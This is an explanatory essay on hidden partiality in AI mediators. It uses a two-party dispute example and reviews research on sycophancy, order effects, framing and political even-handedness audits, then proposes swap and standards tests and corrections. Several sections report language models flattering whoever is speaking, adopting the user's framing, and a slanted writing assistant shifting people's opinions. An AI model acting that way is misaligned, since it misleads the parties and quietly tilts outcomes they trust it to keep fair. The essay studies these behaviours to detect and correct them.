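Ana and Ben can easily correct a factual error in a draft, but they are much less likely to notice when an accurate draft leans towards one of them. The *framing* of a dispute is how somebody describes it: what is at issue, in whose words, and against which starting point. A mediator has to make these choices before it proposes anything, and any of them can favour one party. There is little direct evidence from mediation, and most of it concerns human mediators. The evidence about language models comes largely from experiments in which they gave advice, graded answers or judged strangers' quarrels.

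### Whose account comes first

Mediators typically ask each party in turn for an opening statement. *Disputants' Opening Statements and Persuasive Arguments in Mediation* (Garcia, 2019) describes how the first to speak tries to present their own position favorably and show how the other party was wrong. If Ana goes first, she can point out that equal earnings would cost the two of them $26,000, and Ben has to begin by explaining why that loss is acceptable. If Ben goes first, he can point out that Ana wants more than three times his income, and she has to begin by defending the gap.

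Cobb and Rifkin (1991), in *Practice and Paradox*, studied neutrality by taping more than 30 sessions at community mediation programs in western Massachusetts and interviewing 15 mediators. The article relies mainly on the interviews, and companion papers analyze the sessions. According to Guinee's summary in *Power and Narrative in Groups and Meetings*, they found that the first story tended to be privileged and to "colonize" the later ones because it set the direction of the discussion.

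This evidence comes from a close reading of real mediation conversations, not an experiment. The first speaker might also do better for other reasons, for example if the person with the stronger complaint tends to go first. The effect may also be changing, since Wissler and Hinshaw note in *The Initial Mediation Session* that joint opening sessions are reportedly declining and some mediations now start with separate meetings. In separate meetings, Ben doesn't have to answer Ana on the spot, but the mediator still hears one of them first.

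A language model that receives both parties' accounts reads one before the other, and the order may affect its judgment. The best-known measurements of this effect come from using models as graders. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 pairs of similar answers to the same question, in both orders, and asked which was better. It gave the same verdict both times for 65% of the pairs, and in most of the others it favored whichever answer came first. GPT-4 is an old model, and picking the better of two answers is not the same as proposing a settlement. But neither Ana's standard nor Ben's is clearly better, as with the answers in those pairs, so a small effect of order could decide the outcome.

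### Who is speaking to the model

For the original two-sided test in *ELEPHANT*, Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and readers judge who was at fault. Readers had sided with the writer in these posts. GPT-4o rewrote each story from the other person's point of view, and eleven models judged the narrator of each version separately as either "at fault" or "not at fault". On average, the models judged both narrators not at fault in 48% of the pairs. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5 and 68% for the worst model, Llama 3 8B.

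Klem and Peters ran their version of this test on newer models in the spring of 2026. The table gives the share of pairs in which each model cleared both narrators.

| Model | Developer interface | Consumer chat service |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

Three of the four models cleared both narrators about twice as often in the chat service that ordinary people use. The makers have since released newer models, so the current rates may differ.

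These figures are probably too high. Wang (2026) found in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* that 52% of the rewritten stories had lost important details. If a rewrite omits what the second narrator did wrong, a model can reasonably find that person blameless too. Keeping only the faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, though it remained substantial. Wang's study was a five-week course project, but the problem also affects Klem and Peters, who drew their pairs from the same collection.

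The test also differs from Ana and Ben's dispute because neither of them has done anything wrong, so a model that tells both of them so is correct. Its mistake would be to tell Ana that 54 days was fair when she asked and tell Ben that 56 was fair when he asked. How often a model clears both narrators in the test is only indirect evidence that it would do this.

*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared how seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged the same conduct when replying to the person who had described it and when evaluating it independently. All seven gave significantly different judgments in the two roles, and they switched from blaming the user to clearing the user more often than the reverse. A mediator is supposed to be in the evaluator's role. But if Ana opens the session and describes the dispute before inviting Ben, the model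 has already spent several messages replying to her as its user.

*SyPS* (2026) suggests that a model's tendency to side with the user also depends on cues in the user's wording, such as confidence, distress or a wish for validation. Ben might write that he has lain awake worrying about the machine, and Ana might send a spreadsheet. The mediator should respond kindly to Ben's worry, but it doesn't change how many days he gets under either standard.

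Some models resist this kind of pressure. *SWAY* (2026) scores how much more a model agrees with a position when the user's wording pushes towards that position than when it pushes away from it. The scores of six models were mostly positive. On moral judgments, Claude Sonnet averaged 0.13 and Mistral 0.52. On debate questions, Claude Haiku averaged slightly below zero, and it scored −0.97 when the nudge was a strongly worded question, meaning it moved against the user. A model that moves against pressure isn't neutral either, because Ben could lose ground just by arguing forcefully.

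A model is sometimes right to change its mind. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) tested eight models on moral dilemmas with no right answer. It treats siding with the user as one part of how models revise their views, and tries to distinguish healthy revision from giving in. If Ben reveals that he looked after the machine for years, a good mediator should take that into account, but it should give no extra weight to "equal earnings" because he has said it for the fifth time.

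### Whose words enter the summary

Suppose a mediator summarizes the dispute after hearing from both parties. It could write:

> Ana can use the machine for 54 days and earns $2,000 a day. Ben's proposal gives her 28 days, so 26 days of her capacity would stand idle and their joint income would be $112,000 instead of $138,000. They disagree about how much idle capacity to accept.

Or it could write:

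> Ana and Ben share a machine. Ana's proposal would pay her $108,000 and Ben $30,000, although a different division would pay each $56,000. They disagree about how unequal their earnings should be.

Ana and Ben could check every figure in both summaries without finding a mistake, yet each summary makes a different settlement look like the obvious one. The first focuses on Ana's idle capacity, which suggests giving her more days, up to the 54 she wants. It omits that her plan leaves Ben with $30,000. The second focuses on inequality, which suggests giving her fewer days, down to the 28 that Ben proposes, and omits that his plan costs the two of them $26,000.

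The first summary is also selective about capacity, because it includes only Ana's idle days. Ben can use 72 days, so 16 days of his capacity would be idle under his own proposal and 42 under Ana's. Together they can use 126 days, but the machine is available for only 84, so any division that keeps it busy leaves 42 days of their combined capacity idle.

The choice of unit also affects which proposal looks more unequal. Ana's is more unequal in dollars, with a gap of $78,000 compared with none under Ben's. Ben's is slightly more unequal in days, because it gives him 28 more than Ana, while hers gives her 24 more than him. A mediator that summarizes the proposals only in days, as "54 and 30" and "28 and 56", makes Ben look like the greedier party.

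A fairer summary would give the same facts about both proposals:

Under Ana's proposal, the two would earn $138,000 together, and Ben would get $30,000 of that. Under Ben's, they would earn $112,000 together, or $56,000 each. Ana thinks they should divide the days to earn the most in total, and Ben thinks the two of them should earn the same.

Even this version names Ana first and counts in dollars, but neither party has to argue against a description that assumes the other's answer.

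Experiments with Reddit posts suggest that models often adopt the narrator's description. In *ELEPHANT*, the models accepted the framing of both narrators in 76% of the pairs on average. GPT-5 did so in 81%, although it cleared both narrators in only 22%. So a model can be fairly consistent about who was at fault and still describe the conflict in each narrator's terms. However, the framing figures come from an automatic scorer that may overcount acceptance. Klem and Peters had two people check a sample of 100 responses. One judged that the model had accepted the user's framing in 31% of them and the other in 36%, compared with 53% for the scorer.

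This habit may come from how language models learn to continue text. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) follows open models, including SmolLM3, a small model with three billion parameters, through successive stages of training. On posts whose writers Reddit readers had blamed, SmolLM3's earliest version, trained only to continue text, accepted the writer's framing in 92.0% of its scored answers, and the finished version did so in 92.3%. Over the same stages, the share of answers that offered the writer emotional validation rose from 14.4% to 52.7%. Later training seems to have made the model more comforting without changing how often it accepted the writer's framing. The comparison is rough because the researchers retained only about a third of the earliest version's answers, and larger models may develop differently.

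Mediation also has its own vocabulary, which can displace the parties'. In *The Domestication of Violence in Mediation*, Cobb argues that the language of mediation erases moral views that compete with it. Ben says that it would be wrong for Ana to earn more than he does from a machine they share. A mediator that looks for interests behind positions might record this as "Ben needs a higher income". Giving Ben forty-five days and $45,000 would meet much of that need, but Ana would earn $78,000, so his actual objection would remain. He might not notice the omission, because he does want a higher income.

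The Habermas Machine is evidence that a model can avoid favouring one side, since its statements seemed less opinionated than those of human mediators and did not neglect minority views. But its designers built it specifically to write group statements, and a general chatbot asked to "summarize the dispute" may do worse.

### What counts as the starting point

A party who asks for a change usually has to justify it, while a party who wants no change can wait. Who has to justify their position therefore depends on the mediator's starting point.

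| Starting point | Ana's proposal | Ben's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Equal days, 42 each | Takes 12 days from Ben | Takes 14 days from Ana |
| Last year's schedule, if Ana had 54 days | Changes nothing | Takes 26 days from Ana |
| Equal earnings | Takes 26 days from Ben | Changes nothing |
| No agreement | Gives Ben 30 days he would not otherwise have | Gives Ana 28 days she would not otherwise have |

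The last row is the most even-handed for Ana and Ben because it correctly describes both proposals as improvements. It would be less neutral if Ana had $20,000 of other work lined up, because a breakdown would then hurt Ben more and the starting point would remind him of that.

A model's instructions can unintentionally fix the starting point. Hale and Gratch told their AI mediator to be neutral but also listed "unreasonable demands" among the reasons to intervene, meaning demands that the other party can't possibly meet. Neither Ana nor Ben is making such a demand, since each could live with the other's proposal. But a model that applies the term more loosely needs a standard to judge by. By Ana's standard, Ben is asking the two of them to give up $26,000, and by Ben's, Ana is asking for $78,000 more than he would get. The intervention would then favor whichever standard the model used,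 and a mediator that the other party believed to be neutral would be telling them they were unreasonable.

Similarly, Lee and colleagues decided before each conversation which direction counted as success. Accepting cultural differences may be a good aim for a conversation about neighbors, but a party who sincerely thinks one practice is wrong starts with a low score. Neither study compared different definitions of "unreasonable" or of success, so the two studies show where a leaning can enter but not how large it would be.

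The people who write the instructions can avoid some of this by replacing vague words with tests. For Ana and Ben, a demand could count as "unreasonable" only if no impartial standard supports it. Ben's holding out for all 72 days he can use would count, but neither of their actual proposals would.

### The model's own leanings

A model might treat two accounts evenly and still prefer one party's standard of fairness. In 2025, Hadi Hosseini and Samarth Khanna found that the ways language models divided goods among people did not match human preferences. The models also failed to use money to even out an unequal division, although some did much better when they could choose from a list of divisions instead of inventing their own.

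These were allocation exercises, not mediations, but both weaknesses could matter to a mediator. If Ana were allowed to pay Ben, a model that overlooked payments would leave them arguing about an avoidable conflict. The difference between choosing an allocation and inventing one suggests the form of a request can change which standard a model appears to hold. If Ana asks for "a fair schedule" and Ben asks the model to choose among four schedules, they might get different answers even if neither tried to influence it.

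Matching human preferences would not make the model neutral either. A model that copied the largest group in the Norwegian experiment, the strict egalitarians, would favour Ben. If it copied the average of all the students instead, it would apply a standard that few of them held.

Different models may also lean in different directions. *Beyond Sycophancy* points out that a stance on a dilemma with no right answer reflects the priorities of whoever decides. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* cites earlier work showing that models often disagree with one another in moral judgments. Choosing a model may therefore mean choosing a standard of fairness, even if the person choosing cares only about price and speed. The country where a model was made doesn't reliably predict which way it leans. Klem and Peters cite studies in which Chinese models emphasised harmony more than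 Western ones did, but also one in which the values expressed by the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 were closer to American survey answers than to Chinese ones.

A model can also favour a person rather than a principle. *Need or Reputation?* (2026), which looks at language models as gatekeepers in academic life, reviews evidence that models helping with peer review can favour elite institutions and senior authors. It also reviews evidence that models deciding who gets access to something show preferences based on academic status and region. If Ana were a professor and Ben a student, a model might give her arguments extra weight for reasons unrelated to productive use. A mediator doesn't make the decision as a gatekeeper does, but its proposal can have much the same effect if both parties trust it.

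### Whose meaning gets lost

A mediator has to understand both parties equally well to represent them equally well. Suppose four issues matter in an agreement, and the model reads Ana's view of each correctly 90% of the time and Ben's 75% of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets all four right for Ana about 66% of the time and for Ben about 32% of the time. Even if it then applied an impartial formula to those readings, the settlement would suit Ana better on average.

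Differences of this kind are plausible because language models learn from far more text in some languages and dialects than in others. In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave models texts in African American English and in standard American English and asked about the writers. The models assigned less prestigious jobs to the writers of the African American English texts, even when the two texts meant the same thing. Neither text mentioned race, so someone reading the conversation afterwards would have seen nothing to object to. *Need or Reputation?* also notes that multilingual models may carry over English-speaking assumptions and underestimate harms specific to other cultures.

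A model may also agree more readily with some people than with others. Klem and Peters cite one study in which its willingness to agree differed between Arabic and English, and another in which it was particularly high when the user appeared to be Hispanic. Extra agreement can put the party who receives it at a disadvantage. If Ben hears in his private meeting that his position is entirely reasonable, while Ana hears a frank list of the weaknesses in hers, Ana will be better prepared for the joint session.

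None of these studies tested a mediator. They also leave out a simpler inequality, which is that some people write more than others. Ana might send three well-organized pages and Ben four sentences. A summary that reflects both accounts as written will contain more of her reasons, phrased more persuasively, and the model may fill the gaps in Ben's account with what people in his position usually say.

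A language model could also improve on current practice here. It can ask Ben follow-up questions in his own language for as long as he likes, and help him put his case as clearly as Ana puts hers. Articulate parties have always had an advantage with human mediators, and few parties can afford a coach. The Habermas Machine worked about as well with a demographically representative British sample as with its other groups, which is mildly reassuring about accuracy across different people. But all the participants came from one country, and an average can hide poor results for a small group.

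### Words the parties adopt as their own

A mediator that helps Ben put his case may also change it. Suppose he writes that Ana shouldn't earn more than he does, and the model suggests "I need to be sure of a decent income from the machine" instead. Ben approves the new sentence because it sounds reasonable, but it leaves out the equality and the 56 days he originally asked for. If he and Ana later agree that $40,000 is a decent income, he gets 40 days and Ana gets 44.

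This change would be hard to detect afterwards. If the mediator asks Ben whether its summary is accurate, he will say yes, because it quotes a sentence he approved. He may even have changed his mind. In a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, 1,506 people wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had configured to favor one side. Its suggestions affected what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a later survey.

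That assistant was deliberately opinionated, and Ben has more at stake in his income than most people have in an essay question, so people might hold on more firmly to beliefs about their own fair share. But AI can still influence how people see their own conflicts. Cheng (2025), a companion study to *ELEPHANT*, found that eleven models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. The published version includes three experiments with 2,405 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI system. According to *ELEPHANT*'s summary, validation from the model made people less likely to take responsibility for their actions or apologize to others, whereas a mediator wants a private meeting to make them more likely to do so.

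The nearest evidence from mediation is more encouraging. The Habermas Machine's developers found no statistical relationship between any bias in its statements and how participants later changed their opinions. Participants surveyed almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a particular view. The surveys could miss influence that participants didn't notice, but the statistical check doesn't depend on their noticing it. The results may be more encouraging because the machine showed everyone in a group the same few statements, whereas a mediator who meets the parties privately can suggest different wording to each, and neither will see what the other received.

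### Whether any mediator can be neutral

Human mediators have all of these problems too. The mediators Cobb and Rifkin interviewed thought mediation needed some standards of fairness but could not name them. A mediator who applies a standard without being able to name it can't warn the parties about it. Cobb and Rifkin also cite research on divorce mediators who shaped agreements through "selective facilitation", making some outcomes easier to talk about than others. *Bridging the Theory and Practice Gap* adds that a mediator's self-interest can interact with their power over the process. A mediator whose reputation depends on settlements has a reason to press whichever party seems more likely to give way.

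Helping one party to speak up can seem to the other like taking sides, as the title of *Disputing Neutrality When Mediation Empowerment Is Perceived as Bias* suggests. The paper examines one of thirty videotaped hearings, in which a disputant accused an experienced professional mediator of bias. If an AI mediator asks Ben six follow-up questions because his account was short, and asks Ana none, she may reasonably wonder whether it favours him.

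Some theorists argue that mediators should stop claiming to be neutral. Lawrence Susskind argued that environmental mediators must make sure the agreements they help to reach are fair, and he endorsed mediators with enough "clout" to move the parties towards a particular outcome. The traditional view is that a public commitment to an outcome should disqualify a mediator, because both parties must be able to trust the process.

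Susskind's position is strongest where an agreement harms people outside the negotiation, such as the future residents of a polluted valley. It is much weaker for Ana and Ben, because to ensure a fair agreement the mediator would have to decide what fair means, which is what they disagree about. The traditional position also has a problem, because a mediator that never comments on outcomes would say nothing if Ben bullied Ana into accepting 12 days. But no impartial standard supports that division, so a mediator can object to it without choosing between 28 and 54.

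Cobb and Rifkin more usefully treat neutrality as something mediators do in conversation rather than a quality they have. On this view, asking whether a mediator has no opinions is less informative than asking whether both parties got to say what the dispute is about, and whether either spent the session answering the other's version of it. An AI mediator can meet this standard to varying degrees even if its underlying model has leanings.

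Human mediators are partial too, which is a good reason not to expect perfection from a model, but a model's partiality can add up to a larger total effect. If a model leans by two days towards the more productive party and a court service uses it for 1,000 disputes like this one, it shifts 2,000 days in the same direction. If 1,000 human mediators each leaned by two days in random directions, most of the effect would cancel out, typically leaving a net shift of about 63 days. Human mediators who trained in the same place may well share their leanings, and their total could then be as large as the model's. This would be hard to check, because nobody can put the same mediator through the same dispute twice with no memory of the first time.

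## Testing a mediator for partiality and correcting it

A language model normally starts a new conversation with no memory of the last one, so a tester can have it mediate Ana and Ben's dispute hundreds of times. If the tester changes a detail that shouldn't matter and the proposed days change too, that detail is influencing the model's proposal.

### The swap test

A *swap test* runs the same dispute again with the names, roles or order of accounts swapped, and compares the proposals. For Ana and Ben, the tester could swap whose account the model reads first, which name belongs to the person who earns $2,000 a day, and which of them writes well. To swap writing quality, the tester writes each account twice with the same facts, once in polished paragraphs and once in a few rough sentences.

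That makes eight versions. Running each 25 times produces 200 proposals. All 200 count towards each comparison, because every detail takes one value in half of the runs and the other value in the rest. Each run needs a fresh conversation. The tester should record the days that go to the $2,000 earner, whatever that person's name is.

Swapping the names "Ana" and "Ben" also changes the gender of the more productive party. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) deals with this by using four versions of each conflict, one for each combination of the two people's genders.

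Here is an invented result. In the 100 runs where the model reads Ana's account first, she gets 44 days on average. In the 100 where it reads hers second, she gets 39. The standard deviation is 10 days in each half, so single proposals vary a lot. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

√(10²/100 + 10²/100) = √2 ≈ 1.4 days.

The five-day gap is about 3.5 standard errors. If order made no difference, a gap this large would appear in about one in 2,500 tests. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.2 to 7.8 days, so going first is probably worth about five days to Ana, or $10,000, though it could be worth less than half of that. With only 20 runs, the standard error would be 4.5 days and the same gap could easily be due to chance.

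More runs would measure the effect more precisely, but only for this one machine. To learn about the mediator in general, the tester needs many different disputes. The tester should also calculate the error across disputes rather than across runs, because 200 runs of one dispute are not 200 independent disputes.

### When the average hides the problem

Suppose going first gives Ana ten more days in half of all disputes and ten fewer in the other half. The average gap is zero, but her result in every dispute still depends on the order.

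Language models may change their verdict often when the order of the parties is reversed, even if they have little overall preference for the party listed first or second. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, gave 20 model setups summaries of court cases that had split the appeal judges, with arguments for both sides, and then reversed the order of the parties. Reversal changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the setup, but only eight setups significantly favored the first or second position overall. The least stable, a small version of GPT-5, chose the first party 51% of the time. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of language models as graders, the models had only a mild average preference for the first answer but kept their verdict in only 64.8% of comparisons after the answers were swapped.

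Some of these reversals would have happened anyway, because models don't always answer the same question the same way. Suttle and Lillis measured how often each setup gave its usual answer when it saw no arguments. Gemini 3.1 Pro, at its higher reasoning setting, did so 92% of the time. At that rate, its answers can differ in up to 2 × 0.92 × 0.08, or about 15%, of pairs of runs. Gemini changed the winner in 11% of trials, so noise alone might explain its reversals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 97% consistent at its higher setting, which allows for differences in at most 6% of pairs, but it changed the winner in 18% of trials. A tester should therefore run some versions twice unchanged, and compare how often the results differ with how often they differ after a swap.

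### Making the test hard to recognize

In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) asked 14 models to divide $10,000 among people requesting help with rent, medical bills or education. When the requests in a prompt were identical except for the names, the models mostly split the money equally, and the gap between racial groups was $36. When the requests told different stories, with the names balanced across stories over many prompts, the gap was $121. A model may well recognize identical requests as a test of bias, so the two accounts in a dispute should read as if two real people wrote them. The tester should also use several disputes so that no name always belongs to the same story.

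In that study, the explanation of why somebody needed money moved the allocations several times as much as the person's name did, and often about ten times as much. A tester who swaps only the names could miss this larger effect. If Ben says he looked after the machine for years, the tester should also run a version in which Ana says it. That fact may be a good reason to change the proposal, but it should count as much for Ana as for Ben.

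The tester should compare the wording as well as the days. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) had seven models analyze the same imaginary violations of international law twice, with the aggressor and target swapped the second time. Another model then scored each pair of answers from 0 to 3 on five kinds of difference: loaded language, how serious the harm sounded, depth of argument, legal standards and blame. All seven models were less even-handed about countries in conflict or tension than about fictional or uncontested ones, with gaps of 0.5 to 2.1 points out of 15. The comparison with fictional countries matters because any two long answers differ somewhat. The tester could score a mediator's summaries the same way.

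Some disputes depend on an estimate, such as how many days the machine will spend under repair. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes a way to test such estimates for bias. The researchers ask a model for a number and tell it that a good cause will receive a donation if the number is above a threshold and a bad cause will if it is below. Then they swap the causes. The true number is the same either way, so an honest estimate should not change. To test a mediator, the tester would swap which party gains from a high estimate.

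### A mediator that passes and still takes a side

Suppose a mediator always recommends the division with the highest total earnings. It gives the $2,000 earner 54 days regardless of that person's name, who goes first, or how badly that person writes. Every gap in the swap test is therefore zero, even though the mediator has applied Ana's standard 200 times.

A *standards test* measures where the proposals fall between the two standards. Let *d* be the days that go to the more productive person. Then

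*s* = (*d* − 28)/(54 − 28)

is 0 if the mediator follows equal earnings and 1 if it follows the highest total. In half of the runs Ana is the more productive person, as usual. In the other half, Ana and Ben exchange earnings and limits, so that he gains from productive use and she gains from equal earnings. Three invented mediators would score as follows:

| Mediator | *s* when Ana is more productive | *s* when Ben is more productive |
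|---|---|---|
| Always picks the highest total | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Always gives Ana 46 days | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Always splits the days equally | 0.54 | 0.54 |

If the columns differ, the model is leaning towards one person. The average of the columns shows where the model stands between the standards. In further runs, Ana and Ben can each argue for the standard that pays them less, to check whether the model is following the better advocate instead of the figures.

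One set of numbers can't identify the rule behind a proposal, because several rules give nearly the same answer. Changing Ana's circumstances separates them:

| Rule | Ana's days, original case | She can use at most 48 | She has $20,000 of work elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 54 | 48 | 54 |
| Nash | 42 | 42 | 47 |
| Equal days | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| Midpoint of the two standards | 41 | 38 | 41 |
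| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 36 | 33.6 | 38.1 |
| Equal earnings | 28 | 28 | 28 |

A mediator that proposes 42, 42 and 47 is in effect applying the Nash solution, even if it writes that it is meeting in the middle.

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, also used cases in which different standards favor different allocations. In one, two people value three objects at 45, 20 and 35, and at 35, 40 and 25. Giving the first person the third object and the second person the first leaves both with 35, but nobody gets the second object. Giving the first person the first and third objects, worth 80, and the second person the second object, worth 40, produces the highest total. The models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tended to maximize the total unless the researchers asked for fairness. Even when asked for the fairest allocation, they rarely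 chose the most equal one. But when GPT-4o and Claude were given a list of allocations to choose from, they consistently picked the equal one.

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) had 20 models hand out tasks to 12 recipients of unequal ability and concluded that most models put productivity well ahead of equality. I am less sure that the models were acting on a principle, because their allocations were unequal but not very productive either. The best model earned a return of 69 on the researchers' scale, while a simple rule of choosing among the top performers earned 122. GPT-5 earned 44, barely more than the 39 from giving each task to whoever had received the fewest. Somebody who sincerely held Ana's standard would be unhappy with these returns.

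The wording of the request can also affect a model's judgments. In *Fair Like Us?* (2026), models approved of fewer divisions when the researchers asked whether a division was "fair" instead of "acceptable", although the answers of the more advanced reasoning models changed less. So the tester should use the exact instructions the mediator will have in practice.

### Why no proposal is neutral

An impartial mediator does not have to score 0.5 or split the days equally. An equal split, 42 days each, is the Nash solution in this case, so a mediator that proposes it is recommending the result of one particular formula. Ana could object that the split wastes her productivity, and Ben that it pays her twice as much as him.

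The midpoint also depends on whether the mediator measures in days or dollars. At the 41-day midpoint, Ana gets $26,000 less than under her own standard and Ben gets $13,000 less than under his. For both to give up the same amount, about $17,300, Ana would need about 45.3 days. Declining to propose anything also favors whoever can wait more easily.

The standards test can show whether the score is the same for both people and whether the proposals stay between 28 and 54 days, the range that impartial standards allow. It can't show what the right score is. People can also use the test to check an operator's description of its mediator. If a company advertises a mediator based on the Nash solution, the proposals should fit that row of the table.

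### Published audits and even-handedness scores

No published audit appears to have swapped the parties in a complete mediation by a language model and compared the settlements. Existing evaluations mostly measure other things. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) scores simulated mediations on how satisfied the parties are, how far they converge and how likely a lawsuit is. *From Moderation to Mediation* (2025) has a model use a list of principles to grade attempts to calm online arguments. A mediator could score well on all of these measures while consistently giving one side a little more.

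AI companies test for political even-handedness. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test using 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair asked for the same kind of help but took opposite political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three measures: whether both sides got equally deep and helpful answers (the main measure), how often a model acknowledged opposing views, and how often it refused.

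| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic was grading its own product, but GPT-5's grades for even-handedness matched Claude's 92% of the time, more than the 85% agreement among people on a similar task. The graders differed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers in which one sounded neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. These models are old, but Anthropic still included political even-handedness in its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5.

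OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, each phrased in five ways from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grading model scores the answers from 0 to 1, where lower is better, on five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as its own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing without good reason. The worst scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107, and GPT-5's scores were about 30% lower. All of them did worse on emotionally charged questions, which matters for mediation because at least one party is often angry.

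Both evaluations are more like the swap test than the standards test. A model could get a perfect score by writing equally strong essays arguing for productive use and for equal earnings, and still propose 54 days every time. Anthropic's evaluation also covered only one reply per conversation and mostly US politics.

### Corrections and what they leave behind

| Correction | Main cost | Partiality it leaves in place |
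|---|---|---|
| Running both orders and averaging | Twice the computing | A leaning towards one standard |
| Separate interviews | More time, and neither party hears what the model told the other | Agreement with whoever is speaking |
| Each party approves the summary of its own case | A party can stall by never approving | Wording the model suggested and the party adopted |
| Parallel summaries in each party's terms | More to read, and no shared description to build on | Any leaning in the proposal that follows |
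| Several proposals, labeled by standard | The parties get no single recommendation | The choice of which standards to list |
| A second model as checker | More computing, and false alarms | Leanings that both models share |
| Prompting or training | Possible overcorrection, and training is expensive | The designer's own idea of fairness |

The easiest correction is to average the results from the two orders. In the invented example, this would give Ana 41.5 days whoever went first. The evidence from models used as graders is mixed, because the usual method is to declare a tie when the two verdicts disagree. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that this raised one model's agreement with human graders by 4.7 percentage points, but lowered every model's score by 3 to 13 points on a set of deliberately misleading questions, because it discarded correct verdicts. This is less of a risk for Ana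 and Ben, since neither standard is the correct answer.

Separate interviews stop the first speaker from setting the terms for the second, but the model may simply agree with each of them. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) checks for this by putting opposite opinions to the same model. The model it tested agreed with both sides of questions such as whether cats or dogs are better, at an average rate of 93%. It also agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies, but it rejected the reverse about as often, so that was a real preference. A tester can have Ana ask in private whether productive use is the fair rule, and have Ben ask the same about equal earnings. If the model says yes to both, it is flattering them, while a yes to only one suggests that it leans towards that standard.

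Flattery also makes private meetings less useful. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), a sycophantic model mentioned the other person in a conflict less often than a non-sycophantic one and was much less likely to prompt the user to consider that person's view. The mediator's instructions should therefore require the same questions in both interviews, including one about how the other party sees the dispute.

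**Approved summaries** are a sensible precaution because models leave things out. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), which collected 4,500 judgments of summaries from individual perspectives, found that models under-represented minority positions and that the order of the opinions affected the result. People are well placed to notice when their own views are missing. But *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that the Habermas Machine's high ratings can't distinguish real common ground from a framing that everyone finds acceptable enough. Ben's approval of a summary has the same weakness, so the mediator should show him his original words next to it and ask what is missing, instead of asking whether it is all right.

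To write **parallel summaries**, the mediator describes the dispute twice at the same length, once as a question of output and once as a question of equality, and gives both proposals' figures each time. A good standard from Anthropic's guidelines for Claude is to describe each side's view in a way that side would recognize and support. Ana should approve the first description and Ben the second, and both of them should read the two descriptions together.

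Labeled proposals show the standard behind each number, but the choice of standards can still favor one party. The four bargaining solutions give Ana 54, 42, 36 and 28 days. If the mediator adds the contested-garment rule, which gives her 33, the middle option falls from 39 days (halfway between 42 and 36) to 36, and her own proposal looks more extreme even though no calculation has changed. The parties should be able to add or remove standards before they see the numbers. The mediator should also not pick a favorite from the list, given how differently Hosseini and Khanna's models behaved when choosing.

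A second model used to check the mediator should come from a different developer. In *PRIMEAPE*, the grader favored its own or a related model's answers by 5 to 11 points in nine of the twelve grader-writer combinations tested for self-preference. Even an unrelated checker needs to be told what to look for. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) found that no single checker was best at catching every kind of bias, and its method assumes that somebody has already identified the kind of bias. Hale and Gratch add that models used to label conversations may apply an overly Western perspective, so a checker could mistake an unfamiliar style of argument for a fault. A specific question such as "Does this summary contain both parties' incomes under both proposals?" is likely to work better than "Is this biased?"

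Prompting a model to be impartial is easy but unreliable. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) wrote 60 disputes about matters such as shared property, loans and inheritance, with a paragraph from each side. Every prompt contained both paragraphs in full, and they varied only the order of the paragraphs and which side the user called "mine". GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model both favored the user's side. When they told GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic, it favored the other side instead. The Qwen model still strongly favored the user's side whatever they told it.

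Hiding the information worked better. Christian and Mazor showed each model the answer of a fresh copy of itself that knew the parties only by labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q". The models followed the copy's answer in about 80% of cases, and their bias fell sharply. Some bias remained because they overruled the copy more often when it sided against the user. A mediator program can avoid this by using the copy's proposal directly. But this hides only which party is the user, so how well each person writes can still sway the copy, and the copy can still favor one standard of fairness.

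Other results on prompting are more favorable. Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that a small change to the prompt made many models' political answers more neutral and more widely trusted, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. Anthropic also finds that standing instructions can make a substantial difference, though it says they are not foolproof. It trains Claude on traits such as discussing politics "as objectively and fairly as possible" as well, but doesn't report how much the training contributed.

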